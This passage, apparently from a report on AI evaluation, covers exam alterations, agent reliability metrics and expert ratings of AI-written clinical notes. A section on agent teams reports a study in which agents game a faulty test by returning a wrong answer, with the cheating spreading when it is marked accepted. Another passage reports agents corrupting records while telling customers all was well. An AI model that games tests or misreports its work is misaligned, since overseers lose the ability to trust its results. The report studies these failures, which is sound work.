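Another way to test for shallow understanding is to alter an exam question so that the same knowledge still leads to the right answer, most simply by reordering the options. A doctor who knows the diagnosis will choose it whether it is labelled A or C, but Säuberli and colleagues note that language models are highly sensitive to the order of the options. They therefore asked each question four times, so that every option appeared once in every position, and averaged the results. Averaging suits a study of difficulty, where the effect of order is noise. An employer would want to see the four results separately, because a model that changes its diagnosis when the options are reordered is unreliable.

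A more demanding alteration replaces the right option with "none of the other answers". Suppose a medical question describes a patient with an overactive thyroid and offers that diagnosis along with three others. In the altered version, the thyroid option is gone and a candidate has to see that none of the remaining diagnoses fits. A candidate who has worked out the diagnosis can still answer, but one who relies on recognising a familiar pairing of symptoms and answer may pick the most familiar remaining diagnosis.

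However, the score may fall after this change for several reasons. The model may have memorised the original question, or learned from other exams that "none of the other answers" is seldom right. The new version may also be harder for anyone, since recognising a right answer is easier than ruling out every wrong one. Medical exams pose a further problem because many questions ask for the *best* next step. If that step is removed, the second best may be a reasonable answer, which would make the new answer key wrong. Clinicians would have to check every altered question before anyone could interpret the result.

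An experimenter can separate some of these causes by adding two groups of questions and testing people as well. Suppose a model scores 90% on the original questions and 70% on the altered ones, while doctors fall from 85% to 78%. Harder questions could account for seven points of the model's drop, leaving 13 to explain. If the model also does badly when "none of the other answers" replaces a *wrong* option, leaving the original answer available, then the unfamiliar option is disrupting its answers in some way. If it does badly only on old, published questions and well on new ones, memorisation is more likely. On its own, a 20-point drop shows that the original score was fragile, but not why, or whether the model is more fragile than a person.

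Testers also look for memorisation by comparing models' scores on published and secret questions. Artificial Analysis found that 86 models scored almost the same on both sets in the October 2026 version of AA-Omniscience, with an average difference of 0.2 points, so the models had probably gained little from seeing the published questions. But the secret questions are of the same kind as the published ones, so the comparison cannot reveal whether a model depends on a familiar format. Mancoridis and colleagues likewise point out that a model that scores 95% on one random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another, but that this does not guarantee a similar score on tasks of a different kind.

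Results from one generation of models may not hold for the next. Anyone who relies on a model's exam score for a medical use would therefore need to test the exact model and settings they plan to use on the altered questions.

### From the exam room to the job

Even an exam with a sensible penalty and well-designed alterations doesn't measure how often hard cases come up. Suppose 2% of a call centre's callers ask something that its chatbot doesn't know. If the chatbot invents answers to 69% of those questions, about 1.4% of all callers get an invented answer. If it invents answers to 11%, about 0.2% do. The exam can help to estimate how often the chatbot invents an answer when it doesn't know one, but how often such questions come up depends on the callers, the company's policies and how good the chatbot's look-up tools are.

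Access to those tools may make the chatbot much more reliable than a closed-book exam suggests, but it won't remove the problem of guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when a search fails.

Better exam results don't always come with better work either. GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor's AA-Omniscience result and gained about 90 points on a test of long office projects. But Artificial Analysis found that it lost about 45 points on GDPval-AA, which compares finished work from 44 occupations. By the usual formula for such ratings, its predecessor would win about 56% of direct comparisons on that test. The new model took about half as many steps per task, which may partly explain the drop. An exam of short factual questions would hardly reveal that kind of change.

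Some work benchmarks have rules for invented content that are stricter than any exam penalty. In a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, a single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement. This is closer to how a law firm might treat a brief that cites a nonexistent case.

The most direct approach is to give models an organisation's own work and judge the results as if an employee had produced them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This result reflects one employer's standard for one kind of research work, and a company with simpler or more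 repetitive tasks might well get a different one.

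## Agent experiments with repeated runs and changed conditions

When a trained travel clerk rebooks a difficult flight correctly, a supervisor can reasonably expect the next rebooking to go well too. The clerk will remember the procedure, and is very unlikely to have completed a dozen steps in a booking system by luck. An AI agent that does the same job well may fail at an identical request a minute later. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and one different choice early in a long task can lead to a different search, tool and result. Rabanser and colleagues turned this randomness off where they could, but outcomes still changed between runs. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the provider's servers are.

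Suppose half of all trainee clerks know a procedure and succeed 95% of the time, while the other half don't and succeed 5% of the time. A clerk who succeeds once then has about a 90% chance of succeeding again. Now suppose an agent's success rate on the task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. After one success, the chance of another is 67%, and after five in a row it is 86%. In this example, five successes from the agent are weaker evidence of future success than one from the clerk.

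The example assumes that a person either nearly always succeeds at a task or nearly always fails, but the Marine riflemen's uneven retests give some reason to doubt this. Some agents may also be that consistent on a given task, so researchers have to measure how much each agent's results vary.

### Measuring repeated success

A common measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task, as *WRIT* (2026) gives it, is

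C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. An agent that succeeds in three of four attempts has a success rate of 75%. Those four attempts form six pairs, and both attempts succeed in three of them, so its pass^2 is 50%.

The similarly named pass@k is the chance that *at least one* of *k* attempts succeeds, so it rises with more attempts while pass^k falls. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several versions of some code and keep the best, but it would mislead a company whose agent issues each refund only once.

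In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once, but only 12 every time. The average score alone would have made the agent look stable. It hardly changed when the researchers repeated the runs, because some recorded successes turned into failures and some failures into successes.

Two agents that are both right 70% of the time can differ sharply in repeated success, as they do in Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score, (2*p* − 1)²:

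| | Agent A: 70% chance on every task | Agent B: always succeeds on 70% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Consistency score | 0.16 | 1 |
| Chance of eight successes in a row on one randomly chosen task | about 6% | 70% |

If the eight tasks are different and chosen at random, both agents have a 6% chance of completing them all. B is the better choice when the same task recurs.

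Five runs per task give a rough estimate of consistency that tends to be too high. An agent like A will sometimes succeed five times out of five by luck and look perfectly consistent on that task. Over many tasks, its measured score would average about 0.33, twice the true value.

### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing judge whether a system is dependable. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into 12 measures for AI agents.

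| Dimension | Practice in other industries | Main formula for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: does it behave the same way each time? | Flight-critical software must give the same response to the same input | Average of three scores, for outcomes, actions taken and resources used |
| Robustness: does it cope with changed conditions? | Aircraft sensors undergo tests at extreme temperatures and in vibration | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
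| Predictability: does it know when it is likely to fail? | Nuclear regulators model thousands of possible failures | 1 − average of (stated confidence − outcome)² |
| Safety: how bad are its failures? | US aviation rules aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity) |

The researchers calculate predictability as one minus the Brier score. They compare the mix and order of the steps an agent takes. They also measure how much its use of resources such as time and computing varies between runs of the same task.

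The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the worst violations are rare and an average would hide them. If an agent commits a violation of the highest severity, such as deleting a customer database, in 1% of tasks, its safety score is 0.99. If safety were a fourth equal part of the average, that agent would score only 0.0025 lower overall than an otherwise identical agent with no violations.

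In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that nobody can yet calculate this probability for agents, because there is no agreed definition of failure and no fixed list of what users will ask. An overall score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an 80% chance of working for a week without failure.

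### Results on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, calculations and reading files. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the right state. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26.

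Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, perhaps because airline requests follow set procedures while web research can go wrong in many more ways.

Outcome consistency was low in all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in different orders. The variation in order may not matter to a customer, but it makes the work harder to audit.

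Newer models became more predictable in one respect, as their average confidence came closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, they became no better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they got right than to those they got wrong, and some recent models were worse at it. An employer who wants to send only doubtful cases to a person needs a model that can make this distinction. A model that reports 70% confidence on every case and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which cases to check.

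Including the faulty airline tasks made predictability look worse, because an agent that was rightly confident in a correct answer counted as overconfident when the answer key was wrong. The most common rule violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Faults, reordered data and reworded requests

For the robustness tests, the researchers changed the working conditions in three ways:

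- Faults: tools timed out, returned errors or sent incomplete data.
- Data format: the order of fields changed, dates and times appeared in another style, or "flight_number" became "flightNumber".
- Wording: GPT-4o rewrote each request five times, adding typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One question about Paris became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"

Faults and format changes hardly affected most models' success rates. Rewording lowered them more, especially on GAIA, where several models lost a good deal of accuracy. An agent that slightly misreads an airline request still has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas one that misreads a research question may start the wrong search and build on its results.

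Models may have coped so well with faults partly because the fault test was mild. It triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode, the test program then retried the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries would fail only 10.5% of the time, so an agent would have seen an error in about 2% of its calls.

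The wording test may have been too harsh in places. The cleanup of the rewritten requests removed formatting debris and very short versions, but neither step would catch a request that had lost a detail a person would also need to succeed.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) made larger changes in *AgentPerturb*, which tested ten recent models on 25 professional tasks from banking, consulting and law, and on 25 tasks that involved several software tools. The researchers removed information, added irrelevant material or inserted errors, and an automatic check confirmed that each task still had a solution. On average, the models lost 22% of their original score on the professional tasks and 26% on the software tasks.

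The original scores did not predict these losses well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the unaltered professional tasks, 88%, but fell to 47% on the altered ones and ranked seventh. GPT-5.6 Sol fell only from 85.5% to 80.6%. With 25 tasks, the small gap between their original scores could easily be chance, but the gap on the altered tasks is probably too large to be chance.

Not all of these changes test brittleness, because a competent person would notice some of them. On the software tasks, the most damaging change by far was removing information from the user's request. The agent could still succeed by asking for it, as a clerk should. Giving a tool a false description did about four times as much damage as adding or removing a tool. The tool still worked and gave no error message to alert the agent. Xu and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's failures and found that it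 rarely questioned the altered information.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, studied agents that operate websites and phone apps by clicking and typing. Everyday nuisances such as pop-ups, slow loading and inconsistent labels reduced the success of all seven agents by between 13.8% and 78.6%, even under a lenient measure that counted a task as a success if any of three attempts worked. However, each attempt allowed at most ten steps, so an agent that correctly closed two pop-ups might have run out of steps, whereas a person would lose only a few seconds.

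### How people would do under the same changes

In tests by GAIA's designers, people got more than 90% of the original questions right. Rabanser and colleagues gave the altered versions only to agents, and Xu and colleagues did the same with theirs. Nobody seems to have published a study in which people and agents did the same office tasks under the same changes.

People would probably handle some of these changes well. Anyone who can read a flight table can still read it when the price column moves, and shop assistants routinely deal with badly worded requests. Other changes would cause people trouble. A date such as 03/04 can confuse a reader who doesn't know whether the day or the month comes first, and a new employee given an outdated procedure may well follow it.

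The lack of a human comparison matters most for the larger changes. If office workers also lost a fifth of their score when someone removed or falsified their information, the results in *AgentPerturb* would reflect the difficulty of the altered tasks more than a weakness of AI agents. Testers could give each version of a task to a different group of workers, since anyone who did both would remember the first. They would also need to record time, since workers may get the same result on the altered version but take longer.

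### Problems with the reliability score

An average with equal weights can hide differences that matter to an employer. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 for consistency, 0.9 for robustness and 0.6 for predictability, while another scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Both average 0.8. A company that runs its agent unattended might prefer the first, while one that has staff review every doubtful case might prefer the second, because its stated confidence better indicates which cases are doubtful.

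Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may want other weights, and that consistency has little value in a brainstorming tool. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes replacing the overall score with separate measures and setting a minimum for each before testing begins. This prevents a strong result on one measure from making up for a dangerous one on another, though someone still has to justify the minimums.

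The scores also depend partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues intended them to be independent of it. An agent with a 10% chance of success on every task scores 0.64 for consistency because it nearly always fails. If it improves to 50% on every task, its consistency score falls to 0. Some of the slow progress in reliability could therefore reflect weak early models that failed consistently. High accuracy, by contrast, raises the scores. An agent that is right 95% of the time cannot score below 0.81 for consistency, and it can score 0.95 for predictability just by always stating 95% confidence.

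The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement, though it is a 2024 model, older than most of the models it assessed. It read each agent's record, looked for broken rules and rated the severity of errors from 0 to 10. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an AI judge can be unreliable and list human checks as future work. Converting these ratings into weights also makes errors look milder. The judge's instructions describe a rating of 6 to 8 as "high" and give exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula treats ratings in that range as medium and counts them at half weight.

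The small number of tasks creates further uncertainty, which repeated runs cannot remove. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes variation between attempts at one task from variation between tasks. If agent B from the earlier table were tested on the 26 airline tasks, its score would typically be off by about nine percentage points because of which tasks happened to be included. Adding more tasks would reduce this error, but running each task a hundred times would not, because B gets the same result on a given task every time.

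### Whether newer models are more reliable

The newest model in Rabanser and colleagues' study dates from May 2026. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on consistency. Li, Ko and colleagues gave agents 507 business tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and requests for IT access. Each agent attempted every task 20 times with a simulated customer, and a program checked whether the company's final records were correct and free of unwanted changes.

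| Model | Success in a single attempt | Tasks with success in all 20 attempts | Chance that, after one success, the other 19 attempts also succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 80% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

The last column is the third divided by the second, and it measures how strong a single success is as evidence. A success is weak evidence when it comes from Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, and fairly strong evidence when it comes from GPT-6 Astra, though still weaker than an employer would expect from a trained clerk on a routine refund.

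GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in single attempts, but succeeded in all 20 attempts on more than twice as many tasks. Reliability improved while accuracy did not, the reverse of the earlier trend. A company that compared only success rates would have kept the less consistent model.

When agents failed, it was usually because they did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful search, and some carried on as if the step had worked. In about 10% of failures, averaged across the models, the agent changed the records incorrectly. Sometimes it also told the customer that all was well, so a supervisor who read only the conversation could have given it full marks.

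*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on reproducing the results of scientific papers. Accuracy and consistency also improved together here, and the most accurate model was the most consistent. But the models were far too underconfident, succeeding in 93% of runs while giving themselves an average chance of only 32%. An employer who had staff review every result below 50% confidence would have wasted a lot of their time on correct work.

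Consistency still depends on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests decisions in multi-stage data analysis. In one category, GPT-6 Astra got a task right in all three attempts if it got it right in any. In another, no agent got more than about 11% of tasks right in all three attempts.

It is also not clear that robustness has caught up with accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the three most capable models lost less than half as much performance as the others on average, but with only ten models, the overall relationship between capability and robustness was not statistically significant. The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy is therefore out of date for the consistency of some leading models, but still plausible for robustness and for models' ability to predict their own failures. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) add in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that changing the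 instructions or tools calls for new tests, just as changing the model does.

### Testing agents alone and in teams

All of these experiments test one agent at a time, much as an employer appraises one employee at a time. An individual score may not predict how an agent will behave in a team, because agents can influence one another as well as make correlated errors.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test and told agents to stop and report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could fail honestly, report the problem, or cheat by making its code return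 the wrong answer the faulty test required.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier work. Of those who saw a cheat marked "accepted" there, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Testing agents alone would therefore have greatly underestimated how often they cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

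The mark of acceptance caused much of the cheating. Lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions said that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Without that statement, agents with an empty team record cheated in 4 of 68. But agents also learned the method from the record. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw those cheats still cheated.

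Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating if they came early. When a record contained one unmarked cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours. Among those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This happened on only one of the two problems; on the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents were also more likely to cheat on their next problem in the same conversation if they had seen an accepted cheat (70% against 32%), but most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

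Results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that had been accepted in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. For that model, at least on these problems, testing single agents would have led to the right conclusion about teams.

The experiments cover only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they can't show how often cheating would start and spread in an ordinary workplace. No human group faced the same faulty test, so nobody can say whether 94% is unusually high. Vaid cites research showing that people also break rules more often after seeing signs that others have done so. A sales team with a target it can't reach honestly might do the same, and individual appraisals could miss that too. An employer can still find out how its own agents behave by testing them in a team where they can see other agents' graded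 work.

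## Expert ratings of AI-written clinical notes on a form made for doctors

In most of the agent experiments, a program could check the agent's result. Clinical notes, the records doctors make after seeing patients, have no answer key, so hospitals ask other doctors to rate them. Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to check. Researchers often score these drafts with the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), a form made for notes that doctors wrote themselves. This is probably the best-documented case of the use of a human rating form on AI systems.

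### Nine items and a small first test

Peter Stetson's group produced a 22-item version of the form in 2008 and cut it to nine items in 2012, according to *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful* (Walker, Wang and colleagues, 2017). A rater marks each item from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), so totals run from 9 to 45. The table gives the ideal for each item and what a rater would need in order to judge it.

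| Item | The ideal note | What a rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date | Has the latest test results and recommendations | The patient's chart |
| Accurate | Is true and has no incorrect information | A recording of the visit, or to have been there |
| Thorough | Covers every issue that matters to the patient | A recording or the chart |
| Useful | Is highly relevant, with valuable information or analysis | Mainly the note |
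| Organized | Has a structure that helps the reader follow the patient's course | The note |
| Comprehensible | Is clear and unambiguous | The note |
| Succinct | Is brief and does not repeat itself | The note |
| Synthesized | Reflects an understanding of the patient's condition and an ability to plan care | Mainly the note |
| Internally consistent | Has no part that contradicts or ignores another | The note |

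A rater can judge six of the nine items mainly from the note itself. A language model can score well on all six regardless of what the patient said, because it writes as fluently about invented events as about real ones. An invented symptom should lower the accuracy score, but only if the rater notices it. Even a drop from 5 to 1 on that item removes only 4 of the 45 possible marks, and an accurate but rambling note could lose as many for succinctness.

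The developers tested the form on nine hospital notes from three patients' charts. Seven directors or assistant directors of training programmes and 24 other doctors rated the notes. They agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83, which means that about 83% of the variation in scores came from differences between the notes rather than from the raters. The notes that doctors liked best overall also got much higher total scores than the ones they liked least.

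The test therefore gave some evidence that the form captures doctors' general impressions. It could not show that the form detects invented content, because a doctor who overlooks an invention will overlook it in both ratings. The raters had a fair chance of finding errors, since they could read each patient's whole history and spent 7 to 10 minutes on a chart. But nine notes by human doctors may have contained few inventions.

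### Notes by human scribes

Walker and colleagues tried the form in the emergency department of a Melbourne hospital, where students worked as scribes, typing notes during consultations. They compared 110 of these notes with 110 that doctors had written alone. An emergency physician and either a senior nurse or a trainee doctor rated each note. The scribes' notes averaged 38.2 out of 45 and the doctors' 37.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

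The two raters hardly agreed. The correlation between their total scores was 0.07, and one note got 18 marks from one rater and 41 from the other. Yet scores on the nine items tended to rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.93. This is likely because each rater formed an overall impression of a note and marked every item to match. One rater gave every note 4 for accuracy, explaining that accuracy was impossible to judge without having been at the consultation.

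The researchers had added two yes/no questions, which produced little better agreement. Raters agreed on whether a note had errors or omissions 55% of the time. They reported such faults in a little over 40% of notes, and two people answering independently at that rate would agree about 51% of the time. Raters agreed 88% of the time on whether they could treat the patient using the note alone, but they answered yes for more than nine in ten notes, so chance would have produced about 86% agreement.

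Walker and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use the form for emergency notes. The conditions were harder than in 2012, because the raters had no training, spent two to four minutes on each note and saw only one consultation. Training might help, though some items are vague even for raters who take their time. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024), a study of notes in the US veterans' health system, left out the "useful" item because "extremely relevant" was judged too ambiguous to apply.

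### High scores for notes with invented content

Baker, Dwyer and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT's Ability to Assist with Clinical Documentation*, asked 11 medical students and surgeons to interview people playing patients. Each participant wrote up three histories, one by typing, one by dictation and one with ChatGPT. Bracken, Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare*, give the study's average total scores as 35.9 for ChatGPT, 31.6 for dictation and 30.4 for typing. They cite 36.6 as typical of a good note and 26.2 as typical of a bad one. The ChatGPT notes therefore scored close to a typical good note, although four of the 11 contained invented elements.

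With so few notes, the true share containing invented information could be from about 11% to 69%. Agreement among the reviewers about quality was also poor, and the version of ChatGPT tested is several generations old. The experiment is still a clear example of AI-written notes receiving a high total score despite a fault that would worry a hospital.

Other faulty notes have scored badly. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (2024), ChatGPT's notes averaged 29.7. Bracken and colleagues report that these notes contained an average of 23.6 errors per case, 86% of them omissions. The form has an item for thoroughness, so it is better suited to finding missing content than invented content. Three of the nine studies in the review that assessed the quality of AI-written documents did not check for invented content.

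Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, ran an AI scribe silently in five Australian outpatient clinics before a larger trial. A senior clinician on the project team rated 18 of its notes and the doctors' own notes of the same visits. On an eight-item version of the form, the AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the doctors' notes 34.56. Almost three quarters of the gap came from thoroughness, organization and succinctness. The doctors' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy, 4.83 against 4.67, but that is a total difference of three marks over 18 notes, too small to mean much.

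The clinician also rated the AI notes on how free they were of invented content, and they averaged 4.83 out of 5. This rating did not count towards the total score. The clinician did not rate the doctors' notes this way, so the study can't show which group's notes contained more invented content. The check was also not fully independent, because the clinician compared the AI notes with a transcript produced by the same AI system. If the system transcribed "fifteen" as "fifty", its note would match the transcript despite the error.

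In the 16-week trial that followed, 47% of the 43 staff who answered a survey reported invented content, such as drug allergies or blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed. This is compatible with a score as high as 4.83 out of 5, because participants used the scribe in 75 consultations on average. If each had used it exactly that often, inventions in 0.8% of notes would have been enough for 47% of them to see at least one. Some clearly saw more, since a fifth of those who reported inventions said they were frequent.

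### A blinded comparison of 97 visits

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, ran a larger and better controlled comparison using recordings of 97 visits in five specialties. In each specialty, one doctor who had not attended the visits and an AI scribe made by the company Suki each wrote notes from the recordings. Two clinicians, who could also listen to the recordings, then rated both notes for each visit without knowing who or what had written them. They scored eight of the original items and two new ones, for fairness and suitability to the specialty, and answered a yes/no question about invented content.

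| | Doctors' notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| Thorough | 3.80 | 4.22 |
| Organized | 4.01 | 4.19 |
| Succinct | 4.40 | 3.72 |
| Internally consistent | 4.47 | 4.31 |
| Average of all ten rated items | 4.25 | 4.20 |
| Share flagged for invented content | 20% | 31% |
| Share of comparisons in which reviewers preferred them | 39% | 47% |

The yes/no answers did not count towards the average. The AI notes scored furthest below the doctors' notes on succinctness. If they had matched the doctors' notes on that item, with no other change, their average would have been 4.26, slightly above the doctors' average. Reviewers would still have flagged invented details in 31% of the AI notes.

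The expert reviewers preferred the AI notes. Researchers also use expert preference to compare finished work in other occupations. The overall figures cannot show whether reviewers preferred the same notes in which they had flagged invented information. They may have thought most of the inventions trivial, or valued a complete draft because deleting a false sentence is easier than remembering a missing one.

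Reviewers' preferences also varied widely. The two reviewers in obstetrics and gynaecology chose the doctor's note in 88% and 65% of cases, while one cardiology reviewer chose the AI note in 70%. A single doctor wrote all the human notes in each specialty, so these differences may come from the five doctors' individual styles.

### What the 20% says about doctors and reviewers

The reviewers flagged one in five of the doctors' notes for invented content. If they were right, confabulation is not unique to AI systems. A doctor who writes hundreds of notes a month has stock phrases for normal findings, and could easily add "lungs clear" when nobody on the recording mentioned the lungs. These doctors had not seen the patients, so they could not have been adding findings from an examination. For the same reason, the 20% isn't a good estimate of how often doctors invent content when writing up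 their own consultations.

The reviewers may also have flagged notes that contained no invented content. They had to judge whether any inaccuracy was "due to hallucinated content", which meant guessing at the cause of an error as well as finding it. Reviewers might disagree, for example, about whether a misheard dose was an invention or a mistake.

False alarms and missed inventions both affect the comparison. If the doctors invented nothing, all the flags on their notes were false alarms, a rate of 20%. If reviewers raised false alarms on AI notes at the same rate and caught 80% of the AI notes with real inventions, about 18% of the AI notes contained one. If instead there were no false alarms but reviewers caught only half of the notes with inventions, the true figures would be 40% for doctors and 62% for the AI scribe. The published 20% and 31% fit both cases, but a hospital would draw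 very different conclusions from each.

Palm and colleagues report high agreement on the yes/no question, with a score of 0.94 on a statistic that compares the spread of the reviewers' answers with the spread of random answers. The level of agreement this score implies depends on how random answers are defined. If they are spread over yes and no, the two reviewers disagreed on about 3% of notes. If they are spread over the five-point scale used for the other items, the reviewers could have disagreed on about 24%.

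### Suki's change of position

Suki had an interest in the result because it made the scribe and employed some of the study's authors. The paper called the form a "validated, practical framework" for AI-written notes. Less than a year later, in July 2026, Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality playbook* reported that other researchers at the company had rejected the form.

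Reviewers used the form to rate 84 pairs of notes in four specialties, drafted with two models that Suki was considering for its product. Suki's *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* reports that the reviewers could not agree on what counts as a hallucination and that their accuracy ratings were unreliable. The same reviewers also agreed more about one model's notes than the other's, so the form might not even rank two AI systems fairly.

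Suki argues that a wrong dose in a well-organized note can "vanish from the score entirely". That is true if the reviewer misses it. A reviewer who notices the dose can lower the accuracy mark, although the form gives such errors little weight.

The company again has a commercial interest, because it is developing its own rating method and wants rival vendors to publish their figures. But its criticism also weakens a favourable study of its own product and is consistent with what Walker and colleagues found nine years earlier with human scribes.

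### Counting errors and weighting them by harm

In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025), Draper, Cox and colleagues rated whole notes and also counted individual errors. Actors performed eight consultations, and the researchers played the recordings to seven commercial AI scribes between August 2024 and January 2025. They checked the 56 summaries against corrected transcripts and sorted the errors into three types. Omissions left out something clinically relevant, factual inaccuracies contradicted the recording, and inventions had no basis in it, such as a pipe-smoking habit attributed to a non-smoker. Four doctors rated the severity of each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). In the table, an error is severe if its average rating was at least 4.

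| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of this type that was severe | Share of all severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% | 60% |
| Factual inaccuracy | 8.3% | 17.6% | 20% |
| Invention | 7.8% | 18.8% | 20% |

An invention was about three and a half times as likely to be severe as an omission. But these percentages imply only 204 errors in total, including nine severe omissions, three severe inaccuracies and three severe inventions. Three severe inventions are too few to estimate that ratio with any confidence.

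Because so many of the errors were omissions, a hospital that screened these summaries only for confabulations would have missed 12 of the 15 severe errors. Doctors also leave things out of their notes, but Draper and colleagues did not test notes written by doctors, so their results don't show whether the scribes omitted more than a doctor would.

To compare products, the researchers turned the average severity *w* of each error into a score in two ways and added up the scores. The linear score is simply *w*. The exponential score is

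e^*w* − e

where e is about 2.718.

| Severity | Linear score | Exponential score |
|---|---|---|
| 1: not relevant | 1 | 0 |
| 2: negligible | 2 | 4.67 |
| 3: somewhat relevant | 3 | 17.4 |
| 4: very relevant | 4 | 51.9 |
| 5: fatal | 5 | 146 |

Suppose one scribe makes ten negligible omissions and another invents a single drug dose that could kill the patient. On the linear scale, where lower scores are better, the first scribe gets 20 and the second gets 5, so the second looks four times as good. The exponential scale reverses the order, with scores of about 47 and 146. One fatal error counts as much as two and a half negligible ones on the linear scale and as much as 31 on the exponential scale.

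Most hospitals would surely find the linear result absurd. The exponential scale is more sensible, but nothing in the data shows that a fatal error is 31 times as bad as a negligible one, and a steeper curve would be just as easy to defend. The score also depends on whether the doctors' ratings are averaged before or after conversion to the exponential scale. If three doctors rate an error 3 and the fourth rates it 5, the average is 3.5 and the exponential score is about 30. Converting each rating before averaging would give about 49. The published method averages first, so it gives less weight to a danger that only one doctor has spotted.

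Neither score includes the chance that the error will reach the patient. Draper and colleagues point out that a full risk assessment would have to multiply severity by probability. The doctor who checks the draft will probably delete an obviously wrong diagnosis, so it may be less dangerous than a plausible error.

A doctor also rated the summaries on a ten-item version of the form. Five of the seven products had a median score of at least 45.5 out of 50, though every product made errors. The total scores correlated only weakly with the severity scores. The accuracy item alone correlated more strongly, which suggests that the other nine items weakened the total's correlation.

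### How well the repairs work

Researchers have tried to fix the form by adding an item for invented content, rewriting the form for AI systems, and recording how much harm each error could do.

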